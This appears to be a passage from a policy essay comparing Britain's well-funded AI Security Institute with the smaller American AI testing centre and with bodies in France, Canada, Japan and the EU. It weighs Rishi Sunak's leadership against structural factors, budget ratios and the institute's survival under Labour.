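The centre's management changed more than its mandate. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

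A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been in about April, the month Burns was removed. If they accepted at once, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing. The centre was still officially part of the Commerce Department, but in November two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

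Critics fear that White House control will politicise the testing. A president who wants American companies to beat China, or who has quarrelled with one of them, might want some findings withheld or softened. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing. Nobody has produced evidence that officials altered a test result. But Burns's removal and the order to stop publishing show how easily political officials could decide who led the centre and what it told the public.

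Others think the move could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this view, because the Taskforce grew quickly while reporting to Sunak, and Jade Leung's place in Downing Street later kept the institute close to the prime minister. A tester the president's advisers knew personally might also have had more influence than Fall did over the export controls on Mythos.

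Sunak gave Hogarth a budget and a chair's authority as well as a reporting line, and Hogarth published progress reports from the beginning. By November 2026 the White House had taken on much of the centre's management, but it had not appointed a permanent director or announced any new money for the centre. Moving the most senior people into an office where they advise on policy instead of running tests could also easily weaken such a small team.

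## Leadership or structural factors: Britain compared with other states

In 2026 Trump's attention to frontier AI did not produce a large testing body, while the British institute grew quickly under Keir Starmer, who showed much less public alarm. A leader's attention is evidently not enough to produce such a body, but Britain and the United States differ in so many ways that comparing them alone cannot show how much it matters. Adding France, Canada, Japan and the European Union makes the comparison more useful, because their governments heard the same warnings in 2023.

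### Six governments compared

Most of the table's entries for France, Canada, Japan and the EU come from Araujo and colleagues' October 2024 comparison of the new bodies. The British budget comes from DSIT's (2025) research spending plans for the years up to 2030, and the American budget from the Associated Press story on ABC News. The table counts a company as a resident frontier developer if it took part in the Bletchley meeting on testing and has its headquarters or main laboratory in the country. This measure is rough, but the organisers chose the guests before anyone could know which institutes would do well.

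| | Founded | Annual budget | Technical staff | Pre-deployment access | Leader-level sponsor | Resident frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 2023 (Taskforce), November 2023 (institute) | £60 million | Over 100 | Voluntary, with an interruption in 2026 | Rishi Sunak, later Andy Burnham | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million, plus a loan | About 30 (estimate) | Voluntary, with five companies | Nobody who secured more money | Eight of the nine at Bletchley |
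| France | By October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Emmanuel Macron, mainly for innovation | Mistral |
| Canada | 2024 | Unknown (C$50 million promised at the start) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown in 2024; Mark Carney in 2026, for an international board | None |
| Japan | February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Unknown (€46.5 million to set up) | Unknown | Unknown, but the Office is a regulator | Unknown | Mistral |

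The table supports firm conclusions only about Britain and the United States, because the budgets of the other four are unknown and may not be small. For those four, the dates and the choice of institution are better evidence than the budgets.

All six bodies appeared within about 18 months, roughly as the salience explanation predicts, but they were not independent reactions to ChatGPT. Araujo and colleagues think the process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries and say that Britain often helped to set them up. The New York Times reports that Jade Leung visited Australian government leaders in 2025 and that Australia opened an AI security centre the following year. A government may copy a respected institution without being especially alarmed itself, so some of the apparent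 shared response to danger was probably imitation of Britain.

The salience of AI risk also does not easily explain the scale of Britain's effort. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, called the British institute the only well-resourced one. If the warnings reached every government in the same months, something else must explain why Britain spent so much more on testing.

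### Comparing the British and American budgets

Britain's planned £60 million for 2026–27 is worth about $80.5 million, about eight times the American centre's regular $10 million. This conversion uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on a Hürriyet Daily News report that £120 million was worth $161 million in October 2026. The comparison excludes the extra £120 million that ministers announced that month, because HM Treasury gave no spending period for it.

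British national output is roughly £3 trillion a year and American output roughly $30 trillion, so Britain spends about £20 on its institute for every £1 million of output, while the United States spends about 33 cents on its own for every $1 million. As a share of the economy, British spending is 60 times as high. The output figures are rounded, but a 10% error in either would still leave the ratio between about 54 and 67. If the American total includes the borrowed money and comes to $15 million, Britain spends a little over five times as much in cash and 40 times as much as a share of output.

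People have often reached larger numbers by comparing budgets that cover different periods. In January 2025 TIME put Britain's £100 million at "around 10 times" the American institute's budget, but the £100 million was start-up money for more than one year, while the American figure was annual. Ritchie and colleagues also compared the £100 million directly with the American and EU sums. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the period, using the 2026 exchange rate and output throughout.

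| How to read the British figure | British spending per year | Multiple of the American budget | Multiple as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million every year (a mistake) | £100 million | 13 | 100 |
| £100 million over two years, as Emran Mian told MPs | £50 million | 7 | 50 |
| £100 million over seven years, as Araujo and colleagues understood it | £14 million | 2 | 14 |
| The plan for 2026–27 | £60 million | 8 | 60 |

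Treating the start-up fund as an annual budget overstates the ratio by a factor of two if Mian was right, or seven if Araujo and colleagues were right. Newer figures can be misread in the same way. In May 2026 The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money backed the British institute, and that its American counterpart would receive about $10 million that year. A reader who took the British figure as an annual budget could conclude that Britain was spending 48 times as much.

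The eightfold gap is the better measure of capacity, since testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, while the share of output is a better measure of priorities. Neither measure includes what the National Security Agency or GCHQ spends on studying AI, so the gap between the two governments' total spending may be smaller than the gap between their institutes. Even so, anyone who argues from structural factors that testing should be greatest where there are the most AI companies has to explain why the civilian testing body in the United States is so much smaller.

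### What the other four governments chose

Canada shows that having leading AI scientists was not enough to make a government hire them quickly as testers. Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto produced one of the breakthroughs behind modern AI in 2012, and Yoshua Bengio built his career in Montreal. But Canadian research shaped an industry whose biggest developers grew up abroad, according to *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026). The Canadian government promised its safety institute C$50 million in April 2024, a year after Britain announced the Taskforce. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an overview the Centre for Future Generations published that September, left Canada out because its government had not yet announced much detail.

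Canada did later put a lot of money into AI safety. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that its safety institute and three research institutes received more than $200 million between them in June 2026, though it is unclear how much of this was for the safety institute. The government also invested $150 million in Bengio's work on building safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times what it had first promised its own testers. A government cannot use such research to find out what an American company's next model can do, though Canadian ministers may have sensibly decided that their country's advantage lay in research.

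Prime Minister Mark Carney has taken up the subject too, but internationally. He and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, have been promoting a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. Canada also relies on its allies for security work. Solomon was in London on 13 October 2026 when Canada and Britain renewed their partnership, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

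France is the country in the table most like Britain. It has a similar population and economy, strong universities, capable security services and a powerful head of government, although Macron's party lost its parliamentary majority in 2022. It also has Mistral, which, unlike DeepMind, is not owned by an American company. The French government created an AI Evaluation Center but put more weight on innovation than the British did, and it turned the AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit" when it hosted.

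The French case can be read as supporting the leadership account, since Macron was interested in AI and his government pursued what interested him. But Mistral gave any French president a reason to promote AI companies and be wary of burdening them, whereas Sunak had no comparable independent national champion to protect. France also had less need to develop its own response because it belonged to the EU, which was already writing rules for the whole bloc.

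Before the Bletchley summit, Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima Process, through which governments agreed principles for developers of advanced AI. Three months after the summit, it set up its own institute, which evaluates models and develops standards. A government can evidently lead international talks about AI without becoming known for a large testing team. This matters for judging Sunak's leadership, because hosting a summit would not by itself have given Britain researchers or access to models.

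The EU AI Office is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that testing bodies need a leader like Sunak. EU officials began designing an institution to govern AI in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The Office opened in early 2024 with a unit for AI safety and much broader duties than the British institute, because it regulates the whole EU market. The project did not depend on any single leader. Members of the European Parliament, national governments and the Commission argued over it for years, and the law they agreed gave the Office powers that the British institute lacks.

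But the EU could follow that route because AI companies want to sell to its enormous market. The route was also slow. Britain set up the Taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release, while the EU took about three years to get from a proposal to an office. The European case therefore shows that ordinary lawmaking can produce lasting institutions, but Britain in 2023 lacked a market that large and did not have time to legislate before the summit in November.

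### The case for structural factors

A medium-sized country has few ways to influence AI. Britain's market is too small for its rules to become global standards, and in 2023 the Institute for Government thought Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included the United States and China. Testing was one way to gain some influence, because other governments and even the AI companies might want what British researchers learned.

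Britain was also unusually well equipped to test frontier AI. Google DeepMind had been training people in London for over a decade, the universities supplied the Taskforce's first senior researchers, and GCHQ had secret knowledge that AI companies lacked. Ministers could announce £100 million in funding without new legislation. France, Canada and Japan each had some of these advantages, but probably none had all of them.

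The best evidence for this argument comes from after Sunak left office. Labour had criticised him for relying on voluntary cooperation. After Bletchley, Peter Kyle mocked him as an "inaction man" and called for binding requirements on the most powerful developers. In office, Kyle delayed the law, spoke of companies outspending the entire British state on innovation, and recommended approaching them with "a bit of sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment. Britain's weak bargaining position is the most natural explanation for why two parties with different promises ended up with the same policy.

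These conditions explain why Britain chose voluntary testing over regulation, but they explain much less about why it did so in 2023, because nearly all of them already existed in 2022. Google had owned DeepMind for eight years by then, and GCHQ and the universities were already in place. Britain had left the EU, and Boris Johnson had a large majority in Parliament. In July 2022 his government published a paper on AI in which it told regulators to concentrate on high risks and not on "hypothetical" ones. It promised to consider whether Britain needed "new institutional architecture" to coordinate the regulators, but it proposed nothing resembling a laboratory for testing models.

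Defenders of the structural account can reasonably reply that favourable conditions lead to action only when something triggers it, and that ChatGPT's release was the trigger. But ChatGPT was released in Canada and France on the same day as in Britain, so it can explain Britain's different response only if Britain's particular combination of assets mattered more than any one of them. That may be true, but no other country had the same combination, so it can't be tested by comparing countries.

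A British prime minister can create a testing unit quickly, but can just as easily spend the money on something else, so this power also supports the explanation based on political leadership. A centralised executive increases the effect of its leader's priorities, but does not make a government more likely to care about frontier AI.

### The case for leadership

Sunak's involvement fits the timing far better than conditions that had not changed for years. The Taskforce shifted its focus from growth to safety in the same eight weeks that he took up extreme risk. His later choices, such as having Hogarth report to him and releasing a senior official from his office, also fit this account.

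Unlike a civil servant, Sunak could also ask three chief executives for a favour in the Cabinet Room and expect an answer that afternoon. Without the promise of early access that he obtained, his officials would first have had to get the companies' attention.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that if someone had told him two years earlier that a government would create a body to test models before release, he would have expected it to go "extraordinarily wrong". Instead, he found that British testers moved as fast as a technology start-up. Clark had reasons to be polite about a government that relied on his company's goodwill, but his surprise suggests that people in the industry did not think Britain's existing strengths made a competent testing body inevitable.

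The budget is weaker evidence for leadership than it first appears. If sponsorship includes spending money, it is circular to say that Britain had a large budget because it had a sponsor. Sunak's commitment therefore has to be shown separately from the budget, and the reporting line and the loan of his own official do show it. The first £100 million also came before the turn to safety, so it is evidence of his enthusiasm for AI in general.

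Some useful policy work had also begun before Sunak took an interest. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a summit much like the one he later held. By 2022 the Alan Turing Institute had warned that regulators lacked AI expertise and coordinated badly, which made the need for expertise inside the state easier to see. But four prime ministers held office between the Lords' proposal and the Taskforce, and the first three did not build a testing body. Theresa May and Johnson had years to do so. Liz Truss had 49 days, so we can infer almost nothing from her inaction.

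This record is also a reason not to give Sunak all the credit. He governed after the release of GPT-4, whereas the two earlier prime ministers left office before ChatGPT was released. It is fairer to compare him with leaders who held office at the same time. Their governments also created testing bodies, though mostly later and, in the American case, on a much smaller budget.

### A prime minister without this interest

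If another competent Conservative, one who saw AI mainly as a source of growth, had become prime minister in October 2022, ChatGPT would still have appeared a few weeks later. Ministers would probably still have published something like the March 2023 white paper, since it continued a policy that Johnson's government had begun. They might well have created a taskforce to help British companies and hospitals use foundation models, because the argument for one was that it would raise productivity.

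The chief executives of the AI companies would have wanted to meet any new prime minister, and some officials would still have been worried. But if that leader had listened politely and passed the matter to the technology secretary, the Taskforce's work would have stayed limited to pilots and procurement. The safety summit would probably not have happened in 2023, at least not in Britain. Without it, the Taskforce would have had no deadline that autumn, and the companies would have had less reason to publish their safety policies.

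Britain would probably still have had some testing body by the end of 2024. The United States was already working on its own response to frontier AI, Japan was leading the G7's discussions, and a British government would not have liked to be the only major ally without an institute. It might have put a small team in the National Cyber Security Centre or the Alan Turing Institute. A fair guess is that the team's annual budget would have been closer to the American institute's $10 million than to £50 million, since the American institute is the only other one in the table with a known annual budget.

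This guess may overstate what Britain would have done under the imaginary prime minister. Other governments acted partly because of Bletchley, so without Sunak Britain would have had less to copy. But that government would also have faced the alarming events of 2026, as Burnham's did, and could have built the institute then, so the guess may instead be too low.

A late start would have put Britain at a disadvantage, however. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, and it published findings within six days. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) attributes that access to trust. By then the institute had spent more than two years testing Anthropic's models and reporting their flaws to the company. A government that began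 in 2026 would have had to seek the same trust just as the White House was starting to decide who could see new American models.

Without a prime minister like Sunak, Britain would not necessarily have had weaker government oversight of frontier AI. If Labour had won an election in early 2023, Kyle's demand for binding requirements might have led to a law instead of an institute, or at least to an institute with legal powers. Labour's later delay makes this doubtful, but in 2023 it would have had no existing institute to fall back on, and a new government that had just promised a law would have found it harder to do nothing.

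### Why it was created and why it survived

The leadership explanation does not seem to account for the institute's continued growth after Sunak left office in 2024. DSIT gives its budget for 2025–26 as £66 million, about a third more than the £50 million a year it had under the Conservatives. If the institute had depended on Sunak's personal interest, a dip in funding could have been expected between the Conservative settlement and Labour's four-year one, but there was none.

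Labour's plans for the following years suggest weaker support for the institute. From April 2026 its budget was to fall by 9% to £60 million and stay there until 2030, while inflation reduced its value. DSIT said in a note that the money would "maintain current operations". Ministers would hardly have frozen the budget while the number and abilities of models grew if the institute had been a personal priority, but they would not have promised it four years of money if they had wanted to get rid of it. Most likely, officials made a good case for something that worked, and ministers agreed without much enthusiasm.

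The institute may have survived for different reasons than those that led to its creation. Setting it up in 2023 took a leader's time, because somebody had to choose an unfamiliar task, find a chair and persuade companies to cooperate. By 2025 it had a trained staff, working agreements with developers and a respected software tool, and it would continue by default unless someone important objected. Structural factors probably also mattered more by then, because security agencies and ministers had a use for the findings.

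Few published analyses separate the two questions. Ritchie and colleagues come closest to explaining why Britain created government testing. They describe ChatGPT as making the existing approach look insufficient, Sunak as a leader well placed to respond, and the summit as part of Britain's search for a global role. They do not say whether Britain would still have acted if one of these three factors had been absent.

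Writers disagree more openly about survival. Cavanaugh and Singer stress continuity, noting that Britain built its AI capacity under both Conservative and Labour governments. They also say that an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI products grew up around the institute. In January 2025 TIME suggested that the British institute might offer researchers stability that a "Trumpian Washington" could not. The growth in staff over the next year supports that suggestion.

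Rachovitsa is more pessimistic, and treats the institute's renaming in 2025 as proof that Britain's commitment was fragile. She notes that its public pages replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes. She is right that a minister changed the institute's subject without having to ask Parliament. But she goes too far in saying that it now focuses only on protecting systems from attackers, because its researchers continued to study persuasion and the loss of human control.

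*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is also pessimistic. It rates the institute's resilience as "strained" because the institute has no basis in law and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. The institute does lack a legal basis. The claim that nothing would replace it is only partly right, since anyone could go on using Inspect and former staff could join the companies that check AI products. But no private firm could easily replace the institute's combination of secret government knowledge and early access to models.

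The optimists may also think the institute is stronger than it is because no British prime minister has yet wanted to close it. Starmer and Burnham both found it useful, and since October 2026 it has been part of a security package that several ministers support, alongside £60 million for cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems. The American centre has faced a much less friendly government. Its survival suggests that a testing body can continue without a leader who cares about it, but it has lacked the money and independence to do its job well.
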